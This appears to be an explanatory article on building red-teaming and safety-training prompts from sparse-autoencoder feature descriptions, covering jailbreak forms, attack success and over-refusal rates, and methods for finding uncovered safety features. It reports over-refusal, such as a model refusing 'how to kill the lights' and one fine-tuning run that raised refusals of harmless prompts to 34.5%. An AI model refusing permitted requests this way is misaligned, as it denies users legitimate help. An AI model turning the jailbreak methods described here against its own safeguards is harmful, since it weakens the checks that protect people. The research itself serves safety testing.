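# Generating diverse red-teaming prompts from interpretable feature descriptions

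## What are these prompts, and why start from a model's features?

A red-teaming prompt is a request that tests whether a language model will do something its developers trained it to refuse. Developers collect thousands of these prompts to evaluate a finished model or train the next one. Since early 2026, some researchers have had language models write them from descriptions of "features", which are recurring patterns in the internal activity of the model under study. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a report by the developers of the Qwen language models, gives the fullest account. The most similar method is FAC Synthesis, which Li, Wu and colleagues presented in *Less is Enough* (2026) for generating training data in general.

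### Red teaming, refusal and over-refusal

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points before someone else does. Attacks on language models are usually texts, which testers write by hand or generate with search algorithms (Kumar, Kumar et al., *SAGE-RT*, 2024). A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Many jailbreaks disguise a plain harmful request. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) distinguishes wrappers, which embed the request in a template, from rewrites, which rephrase the request itself.

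Models learn to refuse mostly during safety fine-tuning. Pretraining, the long first stage, teaches a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection that includes harmful material. Safety fine-tuning comes later and uses far fewer examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the developers want, which is a refusal if the request is harmful and ordinary help if it is not. To see whether the training worked, researchers measure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that the model complies with, and the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless test prompts that it refuses. For example, a model whose refusals depend on the word "kill" will refuse "How to kill the lights in my room?", a harmless question from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

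It is easy to improve one rate while making the other worse. When the Qwen Team added 8,000 safety examples to the general training data of the Qwen3-8B model, the ASR fell from 73% to 22%, but the over-refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 34.5%.

This is largely why training needs many different prompts. A model trained only on blunt harmful requests may comply when the same request arrives inside a story. If all its training prompts about medicines were harmful, it may also refuse a question about the right dose of a cough syrup. Variety is hard to get, though, because uniform sampling takes a lot of effort to reach rare cases in the long tail of a distribution, as Li and colleagues note. Evaluation needs variety too, since a developer who measures a low ASR on a hundred rewordings of one question learns little about how the model handles other questions.

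### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state at that token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and its activation vectors have 4,096 entries. A single entry rarely means anything to a person. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) adopt in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly.

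A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, with one number for each feature. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from $z$:

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The function $\sigma$ makes the list sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero. Qwen-Scope does this with the Top-k rule, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is (apart from the offset) a sum of at most $k$ directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction loss, typically the squared distance $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$,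 over a very large number of activations, with no concepts specified in advance.

Templeton et al. and Li et al. get sparsity another way. Their encoders keep every positive entry, and the training loss includes a penalty that grows with the size of the entries. The resulting dictionary has the same form, but the number of active features varies from token to token.

For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 0.2), and a dictionary has four features whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Suppose also that the encoder uses the same directions and the offsets are zero. Multiplying the activation by each direction gives the scores 3, 0.2, −3 and −0.2. With $k = 1$, the Top-k rule keeps only the 3, so the sparse code is (3, 0, 0, 0). The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0), and the loss is 0² + 0.2² = 0.04. The code describes the activation quite well with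 one nonzero number out of four, but it loses the 0.2 and any information the second direction carried.

The real sizes are larger. The Qwen Team trained an SAE for every layer of Qwen3-8B and used the one at layer 30 for their safety prompts. It has about 65,000 features, 16 for each of the 4,096 entries. The team released SAEs for this model with $k$ set to 50 or 100, so at most about one feature in 650 is active at any token. They count a feature as firing on a prompt if its activation is above zero on at least one token. At most 4,000 of the 65,000 features can therefore fire on a 40-token prompt, and fewer do in practice, since neighbouring tokens tend to share features.

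At this stage the features have no names, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes, or simple detectors, "without known labels". The labels come later, usually from a language model that reads the passages where a feature fires most strongly and writes a short description. In an SAE that Li and colleagues used for toxicity detection, one feature responds to questions about cheating in exams and another to the word "According". Most of the work in choosing features for safety prompts is separating features like the first from features like the second.

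No SAE gives a full inventory of what a model represents. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, but the team call the features they found incomplete. *Steering LLMs?* also warns that SAE features in general are incomplete. So even a prompt set that covers every feature in an SAE may miss concepts that the model represents but the SAE has no feature for.

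### Earlier starting points for prompt sets

Researchers wrote safety prompts long before they had feature dictionaries. Some sets came from human writers, who know what a realistic request looks like but are slow and expensive. Kumar and colleagues object that the human-written sets from Anthropic and Nvidia consist of harmful requests phrased as direct questions, which 2024 models could easily detect and reject.

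It is cheaper to ask a language model for topics. In AART, published by Radharapu and colleagues in 2023, a model lists topics, task formats such as emails or memos, and demographic groups. A person prunes the lists, and a template combines the remaining entries into prompts. Kumar and colleagues found the results repetitive, with many prompts starting with the same few words. They work for a vendor, Enkrypt AI, and were promoting a competing method, so their criticism deserves somewhat less weight. It is still plausible, because a model given the same instruction many times tends to repeat the same few answers.

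The competing method, SAGE-RT, starts from a risk taxonomy, a tree of harm categories. Kumar and colleagues took an existing tree with 6 broad categories and 32 subcategories and had a language model split the subcategories into 320 finer "leaf" categories. Models then wrote blog posts, articles, book summaries and social media posts about each leaf. These longer texts were meant to bring up subtopics that the tree does not list. Another step extracted prompts from the texts in nine formats, including direct questions, role play, fictional scenarios and coding tasks. The method produced 51,000 prompts on more than 1,500 topics.

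Their test results depend heavily on how finely the tree divides the categories. They counted a category as broken if at least one prompt in it succeeded, which is a different measure from the ASR above. By that count, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed in 29 of the 32 subcategories but in only 58 of the 279 leaf categories that they tested. A developer with only the coarse tree would conclude that the model is weak nearly everywhere, while the finer tree suggests more specific weaknesses. Even the finer results are rough, because the team sampled only 3,000 prompts per model, or about eleven per leaf, so a leaf without a successful attack may have had too few attempts.

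Kumar and colleagues added the leaves because the original tree put many specific harms into a subcategory for "other" cases, and a generator that works from the label "other" has nothing specific to write about. But their remedy again relies on a language model's list, so a harm that neither the tree's makers nor the model listed gets no leaf. Human writers and AART have the same limitation, because somebody has to think of a situation before a prompt about it can exist, and the finished set does not show which situations are missing. Counting distinct words or measuring distances between texts does not help much either. These measures show that prompts differ from one another, but Li and colleagues argue that much of this variation has little bearing on what a model learns from them.

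### The case for starting from features

The Qwen Team propose using the model's own features to find gaps in safety data. They argue that a model learns many concepts during pretraining, including some about situations that safety data rarely cover. Safety fine-tuning links some of these concepts to a behaviour, such as refusing, but misses others because no training example involves them. If an SAE has features for both groups, a researcher can run the existing safety data through the model and note which safety-relevant features never activate. The researcher then has a list of candidate gaps, each with a description, without having had to imagine the situations beforehand.

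This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. The Qwen Team draw on Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who traced how features influence one another inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One set of features responded to particular dangers, mostly in text resembling pretraining data. These fed into a second set that responded to many kinds of harmful requests, mostly in conversations between a user and an assistant. Dictionaries that the team trained on pretraining data alone contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues call this "suggestive of the hypothesis" that the model learns many separate categories of harm in pretraining and that fine-tuning connects them to a general signal that triggers refusal. They studied only one model and report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about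 a quarter of the prompts they try.

Zhao and colleagues offer a different kind of support. They compared activations in three open chat models, two from the Llama family and one from Qwen, at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. When the models complied with harmful requests, the activations at the first point were closer, on average, to those for harmful requests the models refused. At the second point, they were closer to those for harmless requests the models accepted. So a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. The Qwen Team's argument needs this kind of loose connection between representing harm and refusing, but the experiment concerns harmfulness in general and doesn't show whether a given rare concept is unconnected to refusal.

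There is also evidence that the roles of the two training stages are less distinct. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines models without safety fine-tuning. In the discussion of the post, its author reports that one of them, Pythia 12B, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt marked only who was speaking. With a system prompt that described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, often clumsily. Some link between harm and refusal therefore exists before safety training, presumably because the pretraining text includes examples of people refusing things.

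A weaker point in the argument, to my mind the weakest, would be the step from an absent feature to a bad behaviour.

If no safety example activates a feature, the data have a gap. The model may still respond well to prompts that activate the feature, because refusals learned on neighbouring topics can carry over. Templeton and colleagues similarly caution that a model can have a safety-relevant feature, such as one for lies, without tending to lie. The Qwen Team acknowledge that feature coverage, the share of target features that the data activate, does not by itself guarantee better behaviour. Training experiments are needed to test whether filling the gaps helps.

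### From a feature to a finished prompt

The feature for cheating in exams illustrates the procedure. A language model describes the feature from the passages on which it fires. A second model judges how relevant the description is to safety, and the researchers check whether any example in their existing safety data, the seed set, makes the feature fire. If none does, the feature is considered missing and becomes a priority target. A generator model turns the description into a direct request, such as how to use a phone unnoticed during a test. It then rewrites the request into adversarial variants that keep the intent but change the form, perhaps by moving the question into a piece of fiction. Each prompt is then paired with the answer that the model in training should learn to give, which is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and ordinary help if it is harmless. The researchers run each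 prompt through Qwen3-8B and its SAE and keep it only if the target feature fires. The Qwen Team used the remaining examples for safety fine-tuning, but the prompts alone could also serve as a test set.

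## How does a feature get its description, and how reliable is it?

The model that writes the safety prompts works only from a description of the feature, a sentence or two such as "questions about cheating in exams". If the description is wrong, the prompts will be about the wrong thing, and if it is only vague, they may sound right but fail to activate the feature.

### Writing the description

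The explainer is the language model that writes the descriptions. To find passages for it, researchers run a large collection of text through the model under study and its SAE, record how strongly each feature activates at each token, and pick the passages with the highest values. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier studies that used from 5 to 40 passages per feature.

The explainer reads these passages, with the active tokens marked, and states what they have in common. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published software that marks the tokens with double angle brackets. One of its examples has brackets around "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" in three unrelated sentences, so a good explainer should say that the feature responds to idioms. The group also tried giving the explainer extra material, such as instructions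 to reason step by step, the activation values, and the tokens that the feature makes the model more likely to produce next. None of these additions improved the scores significantly, and the explainer tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer descriptions.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, describe each feature from the ten passages that activated it most strongly, each at most 32 tokens long. The model could answer "Cannot Tell" if it found no pattern, and it had to check its summary against the passages in a separate conversation. *Qwen-Scope* names two possible sources for the descriptions behind its safety prompts, the most strongly activating passages or an existing automatic pipeline, but doesn't specify which the team used. Results on other models are therefore only a rough guide to how good *Qwen-Scope*'s descriptions are.

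### Simulation and detection

A description is a guess about when a feature fires, and researchers can test it on new text. An older test is simulation, which OpenAI researchers applied to GPT-2 in 2023. A second language model uses the description to predict the feature's activation at every token in a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

EleutherAI objects that simulation scores broad descriptions too highly. Its example is a feature that fires on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad. It has high recall because it fits every passage on which the feature fires, but low precision because it also fits passages about bus stops. The description "stop after don't" is too narrow, with high precision but low recall. A simulator given the broad description could mark every "stop" as active and still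 get a high correlation.

Detection is a simpler test in which a model reads the description and a few whole passages, then says which of them activate the feature. For each feature, EleutherAI used 50 passages that activate it, five from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 20 random passages that do not. In a variant called fuzzing, the model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. The average of the two scores correlated at 0.61 with the simulation score, although the scoring models failed almost completely to recognise wrongly placed marks.

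Both are far cheaper than simulation. The table gives EleutherAI's cost estimates per million features at July 2024 prices, with scoring on five passages per feature.

| Step | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the description | $160 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing | $125 | $2,540 |
| Simulation | $4,700 | $96,000 |

At those prices, even the more expensive model could describe all 65,000 features of one Qwen3-8B layer for a little over $200, so cost is no longer a good reason to leave features undescribed.

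Detection can give a good score to a description that is too broad for writing safety prompts, because its counterexamples are random passages and few of them are close to the subject. Suppose a feature fires only on threats in crime novels and the explainer calls it "violence". That description will separate the novels from recipes and football reports well enough to get a good detection score, but a generator that works from it may write nothing that resembles a threat in a crime novel.

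### Generation scoring

In generation scoring, a language model reads a feature's description and writes new texts that should activate the feature. The researchers run these texts through the model under study and its SAE and count how many activate it. Red-teaming prompts are written from descriptions in the same way, so a feature's generation score roughly predicts how many of the prompts written for it will be usable.

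In an early test, EleutherAI had a model write ten texts for each of 300 descriptions of GPT-2 features. A significant fraction of the descriptions produced no sentences that activated the feature. The group suggests that the writing model may have been too weak, or that the descriptions may have left out context required for the feature to activate.

Puri and colleagues turned the idea into a metric called clarity. They collect the feature's activations on generated texts, $A_c$, and on passages drawn at random from ordinary text, $A_n$, and compare every possible pair:

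$$\text{clarity} = \left|\,2\cdot\frac{\text{number of pairs with } a_c > a_n}{|A_c|\cdot|A_n|} - 1\,\right|$$

A clarity of 1 means that the two groups separate perfectly, and a clarity of 0 means that the generated texts do no better than random ones. Suppose that 46 of 100 generated texts make a feature fire and that it never fires on the random passages. The 46 win all their comparisons and the other 54 tie. If a tie counts as half a win, as is usual for this kind of statistic, the generated texts win 73% of the comparisons and clarity is 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46. For a feature that rarely fires on ordinary text, clarity is therefore roughly the share of generated texts that make it fire.

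Puri and colleagues also use existing text to measure two properties. Responsiveness is high if passages that match the description activate the feature more strongly than passages that don't. Purity is high if the strongest activations all come from matching passages. They tested 1,000 random features of each type from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. SAE features scored higher than individual neurons on responsiveness (0.78 against 0.74) and purity (0.69 against 0.61), but lower on clarity (0.57 against 0.67).

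The team found a cluster of SAE features whose descriptions were approximately right, with decent responsiveness and purity, but not precise enough to produce text that strongly activated the feature. This is a problem for anyone who wants to write prompts from SAE features. For example, one feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was "belt". A reader who checks the passages that activate the feature most strongly will see "belt" in all of them and find nothing wrong with the description, but a generator given that description will write about trousers.

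Larger dictionaries made the problem worse. With the team's own descriptions, clarity fell from 0.57 for an SAE with 16,000 features to 0.46 for one with 65,000, about the size the Qwen Team used. With the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, it fell from 0.43 to 0.29. Puri and colleagues suspect that a larger dictionary splits concepts more finely, which makes each one harder to describe. If so, there is a trade-off, because fine distinctions also make a large dictionary attractive for finding gaps in safety data.

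A generator can usually make up for the average clarity of 0.46 by trying again, but retrying is often not enough for features with much lower clarity. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For five attempts, this is 95% when $p = 0.46$ but only 23% when $p = 0.05$. Real attempts are also less independent than the formula assumes, because a model that misreads "belt" once will probably misread it again. The features with the worst descriptions are therefore likely to end up without prompts, and nothing suggests that they are the least important for safety.

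Generation scores for ordinary text may also somewhat overstate how well generation works for safety prompts. In the usual test, the writing model can produce any kind of text, including a news report or a page of dialogue. A safety prompt has to be something a user would ask, and some features may fire mostly on other kinds of text. The adversarial variants then change the wording again.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) defined success differently in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They had a model write five sentences that should activate a feature and five neutral ones, and a description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. This test is easy for a sparse feature to pass, because one success out of five is enough if the neutral sentences all score zero. A prompt writer with the same result would have to throw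 away four out of five prompts. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which replaces free-text descriptions with a structured language, uses clarity alongside FADE's other metrics.

Puri and colleagues raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61 by adding 20 worked examples to the explainer's instructions, and from 0.56 to 0.60 by showing the explainer 50 passages instead of 5. The choice of explainer made a larger difference. Clarity was 0.39 with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and 0.61 with GPT-4o. These models were all from 2024, and stronger explainers might well do better, though GPT-4o scored only 0.03 higher than GPT-4o mini.

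### Describing what a feature does to the output

The passages that activate a feature show which inputs it responds to, but not how it affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a description should cover both. One of their features activates mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business, and when active, it makes the model more likely to produce words about war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest that the feature is about trade wars and bidding wars, which neither would suggest alone.

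They tested two ways to describe a feature's effect on the model's output. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into scores for possible next tokens, then gives the explainer the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The other runs the model on 32 random text fragments, amplifies the feature, and records which tokens' scores change most. Both need far less computation than searching a large collection of text.

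Descriptions from activating passages were usually better at predicting what activates a feature, and output-based descriptions were better at predicting its effects. Combining all three methods beat each single method on both tests. For Gemma 2, the gain over the best single method was 6% to 10%. This result seems to conflict with EleutherAI's finding that a list of promoted tokens does not help, but EleutherAI asked models to classify existing passages, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked them to write new sentences, which is closer to writing prompts.

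A description of only how a feature affects the model's output would be a poor basis for a prompt. EleutherAI found a feature in Pythia, a family of small open models, that activates on assorted function words and punctuation and makes female pronouns more likely. "Promotes female pronouns" correctly describes the feature, but a generator that follows this description will write sentences full of "she" and "her", which are not what activates the feature.

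### Descriptions of safety features

The features in these studies come from general text, and most have nothing to do with safety. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) focused on four kinds of risky content: pornography, politics, violence and terror. They trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, selected features that respond to these subjects, and published descriptions and scores for 1,758 of them.

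Their explainer reads passages from several levels of activation, not only the strongest ones. To score the descriptions, the team simplified simulation by having a reasoning model read a text in eight segments and predict whether each one activates the feature, rather than predict a number for every token. In a test on 1,058 safety features, the scores correlated at 0.8 with those from token-by-token simulation, and the reasoning model generated about 55% fewer tokens.

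The scores varied a lot with the explainer. With DeepSeek-R1, 80% of the descriptions passed the team's threshold for an interpretable feature, compared with 72% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 43% for QwQ-32B. The threshold is a correlation of 0.2, which is low, since it accounts for 4% of the variance in the activations. Even DeepSeek-R1 averaged only 0.33, which Weng and colleagues consider comparable to earlier work.

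It is also unclear how well these scores predict a description's usefulness for writing prompts, because they come from simulation. Puri and colleagues found that the tenth of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose descriptions scored highest in ordinary simulation had only marginally better clarity than the rest, and worse purity. Writing prompts from the highest-scoring Safe-SAIL features might therefore bring little benefit over using other features. Weng and colleagues also note that their catalogue does not yet cover newer concerns such as privacy leaks or deceptive behaviour by models, and that description quality may vary between languages.

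Li and colleagues had two graduate students check a random sample of the features that GPT-4o mini had marked as relevant to a task, using the same passages the model had seen. Both students confirmed the relevance of 84% of the features for toxicity detection, 85% for reward modelling (scoring answers by human preference) and 86% for instruction following. The paper's text gives a sample of 100 features per task, with about 5% judged unclear, but the accompanying table gives 200 features and 9% to 11%.

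The students judged only features that the model had already selected, so the figures don't show how many relevant features it missed. They also saw only the passages that activated each feature most strongly, so they couldn't notice if a feature also fired on something else, and they would probably have accepted "belt".

The team's second test is more informative because it shows how annotation errors affect the trained model. They deliberately damaged the annotations, generated new data, and trained a toxicity classifier on it. They measured the classifier's performance by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the classifier ranks toxic texts above harmless ones.

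| Damage to the annotations | Feature coverage | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 62.6% |
| 10% of relevance labels flipped | 77.1% | 61.6% |
| 20% of relevance labels flipped | 72.9% | 59.7% |
| 20% of descriptions cut short | 79.0% | 61.8% |
| 20% of descriptions swapped for those of other features | 70.6% | 58.9% |

With a fifth of the descriptions swapped, the method scored 58.85%, against 58.83% for the best competitor. Its lead had been nearly four points before the swap, and both methods' scores vary by around four points between runs. Li and colleagues conclude that performance remains relatively stable and that the method still beats every competing one. This is strictly true, but a fairer reading is that bad descriptions can eliminate the method's advantage without ruining its performance. Cutting descriptions short did much less harm than swapping them, which suggests that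 a generator works better with a description that lacks detail than with one about the wrong subject.

### What poor descriptions do to a prompt set

Many descriptions are based only on a feature's strongest activations, and these descriptions tend to be too narrow. EleutherAI found that GPT-2 descriptions did better when the explainer saw passages from the whole range of activations. A feature for deception might fire most strongly on phone scams and more weakly on forged references and fake reviews. If the explainer sees only the scams, the generator will write twenty prompts about phone scams, a less varied set than the feature allows. The generation score may not reveal this problem, because all twenty prompts may make the feature fire. Sampling from the whole range is an easy remedy, but it may make the description vaguer, because weak activations are often less closely related to the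 feature's main pattern.

When a description is too broad, many of the prompts written from it won't activate the feature. The feature check removes those prompts before they reach the training data, so a bad description means more attempts are needed. This is the best general answer to worries about description quality, but it is weaker when only a few prompts pass. Suppose the generator writes a hundred requests involving belts, and only the two that happen to contain "under my belt" pass. The check has worked as intended, but those two prompts still have little to do with what the description was supposed to express.

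A related problem is that a description can be broader than its feature. To produce varied prompts, a generator will split "financial fraud" into card fraud, false invoices and tax evasion, but the feature may fire only on card fraud. In that case, only the card fraud prompts remain after the check. The label is still "financial fraud", so a developer reading the list of covered features will think the set contains more than it does. Developers can detect this by generating texts for each subtype separately and comparing how often they make the feature fire.

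Other features respond to several things at once. Weng and colleagues had a language model rate how many loosely related concepts each description mixes, from 0 to 10. The average for each of their SAEs was between 1.2 and 1.7, so most descriptions were fairly focused. One of their reference examples, rated 3, combines people collapsing, medical emergencies and failed computer processes. A generator told to write a safety prompt from it would presumably write about the emergencies and leave out the computers. This may be harmless, but a prompt about the emergencies could also activate the feature for a reason that has little to do with risk.

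Language can cause a similar mismatch. Puri and colleagues warn that an explainer may describe a feature for the English expression of a concept as if it represented the concept in general, but mention the language when a similar feature responds to French, for example. A generator would then lack the information that the first feature needs English text.

Some gaps come from the SAE, such as those caused by feature absorption, and no description can repair them. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for theft and another for bicycle theft. An SAE has to reconstruct each activation from few features, so on a text about a stolen bicycle it can use the bicycle-theft feature alone to represent both the specific and the general meaning. The theft feature then fires on stolen cars and wallets but not on stolen bicycles. Its description, "theft", looks good, but the explainer receives only passages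 on which the feature fires, so none of them show the exception.

Absorption can cause two kinds of error. The feature check may reject a sound prompt about a stolen bicycle. And if the seed set has many prompts about stolen bicycles but none about other thefts, the theft feature will count as missing although the model has seen plenty of theft. Weng and colleagues report a possible case of absorption, though they don't use the term. Three of their features respond to the addresses of adult websites but barely activated for one well-known site, even though the model confidently classified it as adult content. They suggest that the model may rely on other features for this site, or that its internal association between the site and explicit content is weak.

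The features an SAE learns depend partly on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, and Puri and colleagues cite their work as a reason to doubt how reliably SAEs break down a model's activity. Two teams using the same method on the same model could therefore get different lists of missing features and write different prompts.

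This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify that a safety set is complete. It matters less for someone who just wants more varied training data, since two different lists can both be useful. Li and colleagues have some evidence for the second case. They repeated their toxicity experiment with dictionaries of 16,000 to 131,000 features and with 10 to 40 active features per token, and AUPRC stayed between 59.7% and 62.9%. However, they did not vary the random starting point of the dictionary's training. A team worried about this could train two SAEs and write prompts for each one's missing features. Li and colleagues trained theirs in about four and a half hours on four Nvidia H100 processors, so most developers should be able to afford a second one.

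## How is a feature chosen and turned into a direct request?

Most features in the Qwen Team's dictionary probably have little to do with safety. To write safety prompts, a team has to find the safety-relevant features that its existing data does not cover, then turn each feature's description into a request a user might make.

### Target features and missing features

The Qwen Team took their seed set from WildJailbreak, a 2024 collection of safety training data. Its prompts are either harmful or harmless and either direct or adversarial, and the team sampled from all four types. They used the seed set to check what existing data cover and did not expect it to include every risky situation.

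They run each seed example through the model and its SAE. If $a_{i,t,f}$ is the activation of feature $f$ at token $t$ of example $i$, the firing indicator is

$$h_{i,f} = \mathbb{1}\left[\max_t a_{i,t,f} > \epsilon\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The team set the threshold $\epsilon$ to 0. A second variable records whether at least one example in the seed set makes the feature fire:

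$$c_f(D_{\text{seed}}) = \mathbb{1}\left[h_{i,f} = 1 \text{ for at least one } i \in D_{\text{seed}}\right]$$

One faint activation has the same effect on $c_f$ as a thousand strong ones. The team describe the measure as intentionally coarse.

Many features with $c_f = 0$ are useless for safety training, so a language model acts as a relevance judge. It gives each feature a score $s_f$ between 0 and 1, which estimates whether the feature corresponds to behaviour that is useful for safety fine-tuning. The target set $\mathcal{T}$ contains every feature that scores at least $\tau$, and the missing set contains the targets that no seed example activates:

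$$\mathcal{T} = \{f : s_f \ge \tau\}, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{\text{miss}} = \{f \in \mathcal{T} : c_f(D_{\text{seed}}) = 0\}$$

If the budget allows, the team can also write prompts for targets that fire on only a few seed examples. *Qwen-Scope* doesn't give the value of $\tau$ or the number of targets, but it reports that its synthetic data activated 99.74% of the target set, so the set must contain at least 378 features.

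### An example with six features

Suppose a dictionary has six features, the seed set has three prompts, and $\tau$ is 0.6. Prompt A asks how to run a phone scam, prompt B asks for the right dose of a cough syrup, and prompt C asks for a short story about a forged sick note. The table lists each feature's strongest activation on each prompt.

| Feature description | A | B | C | $c_f$ | $s_f$ | Result |
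|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Phone scams | 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | Target, covered |
| 2. Doses of medicines | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | Target, covered |
| 3. Forged documents | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.80 | Target, covered |
| 4. Cheating in exams | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | Target, missing |
| 5. The word "According" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | Not a target |
| 6. Phrases with "without" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | Not a target |

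The target set is {1, 2, 3, 4} and the missing set is {4}. Features 5 and 6 never fire either, but the judge's low scores exclude them.

Feature 3 counts as covered because of a single activation of 0.1. If $\epsilon$ were 0.5, it would be missing too. The team's option of adding rarely activated targets would not help here, because it depends only on how often a feature fires, regardless of strength, and features 1 and 2 also fire on just one prompt each.

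The size of the seed set also affects which features appear to be missing. If a feature fires on one in 1,000 prompts in the full collection, a random sample of 1,000 prompts will miss it about 37% of the time. The team would then generate new prompts about something their data already contain. A larger sample makes this error less likely but can hide real gaps. A feature that fires by accident on one prompt in 2,000 has an 86% chance of firing at least once among 4,000 prompts, even if none of them is about its subject.

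### What the relevance judge can overlook

The judge in *Qwen-Scope* scores a feature from its description alone, so a feature with a poor description can be rejected before anyone writes a prompt for it. Feature 6 in the example has such a description if its strongest passages are "without getting caught" and "without my parents finding out". The description gets the wording right but leaves out what the passages have in common, so it gives the judge no basis for a high score.

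Li and colleagues give their judge, GPT-4o mini, the feature's description and some of the passages. It answers "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No", and any answer except "No" counts as relevant. They also tell the judge not to be "too mean", which presumably helps borderline features pass. In *SAFER* (2025), a study of reward models, GPT-4o and human annotators read the active token, its activation value and the surrounding text, then rate the feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5 and briefly justify the rating.

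*SAFER* can give its top score to both features for unsafe content and features for refusals. That makes sense for studying a reward model, but a refusal feature is a poor starting point for a red-teaming prompt because users rarely write refusals. A judge that selects features to turn into prompts needs a narrower question, such as whether a user's request could express the feature.

A judge also needs criteria for what counts as harm. Li and colleagues supply a list that includes various crimes, sexual content, defamation, theft of intellectual property, requests for private information, attacks on groups of people, and self-harm. This list is a small risk taxonomy, so it partly brings back the main weakness of the older prompt sets. If the dictionary contains a feature for a harm that nobody listed, the judge may reject it.

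The judge, GPT-4o mini, did not keep strictly to the list. It answered "Yes" for a feature about cheating in exams, which the list does not include, and called it academic dishonesty. This was sensible, but it means the target set depends on what the judge itself classifies as harmful. Another judge might have answered "No" from the same list.

Errors by the judge change the list of missing features quite a lot. When Li and colleagues flipped 10% of the relevance labels at random, 82% of the features in either the old or the new missing set were in both. With 20% flipped, the figure was 67%. The trained classifier got only a little worse, so a different list can still be useful, but the list is not a precise inventory of a model's gaps.

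The selection criterion can matter even more. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) uses features to select training examples from existing data. When a language model decided which features in a public dictionary for Llama were related to safety, 8,718 remained for the red-teaming dataset TRIDENT-Edge. The paper's main selection method found 54,390 features for the same dataset and dictionary.

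That study drops every feature that never fires on the available data. This is reasonable for choosing among existing examples, since a feature that fires on none of them gives no reason to pick one example over another. But the dropped features are the ones a prompt writer most wants to find.

A judge can only assess features in the dictionary. The same study trained another SAE on equal amounts of safety and general text. With this SAE, the selection for TRIDENT-Edge grew by 4,339 features to 58,729, and 11,776 of these had index numbers absent from the original selection. An index number is only a position in the dictionary, so a new number does not necessarily mean a new concept. Even so, an SAE trained mostly on ordinary text may lack separate features for some safety concepts.

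### Using an anchor corpus

Li and colleagues define a missing feature by comparing two datasets. One is the seed data. The other is an anchor corpus, a larger collection that should represent the task. If $F_{\text{anchor}}$ and $F_{\text{seed}}$ are the relevant features that fire on at least one example in each dataset, then

$$F_{\text{miss}} = F_{\text{anchor}} \setminus F_{\text{seed}}$$

The backslash means "without", so a feature is missing if it fires somewhere in the anchor corpus and nowhere in the seed data. For toxicity detection, the anchor corpus was 8,637 examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 collection of ordinary requests for help and deliberate attacks. This comparison found 214 missing features. For reward modelling, the comparison used 4,000 examples and found 312.

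In the six-feature example, the anchor corpus might activate every feature except cheating in exams, and the judge might read the passages for feature 6 and accept it as relevant. Features 1, 2 and 3 fire in both datasets and the judge rejects feature 5, so the missing set would be {6}. The Qwen Team's method gave {4} from the same dictionary and seed prompts, so the two lists don't overlap.

An anchor corpus helps exclude features that no prompt can activate. Some safety-relevant features may respond only to court reports or program code, and a generator could try many user questions without activating them. If a real request has already activated a feature, a generator has a better chance of writing another request that does.

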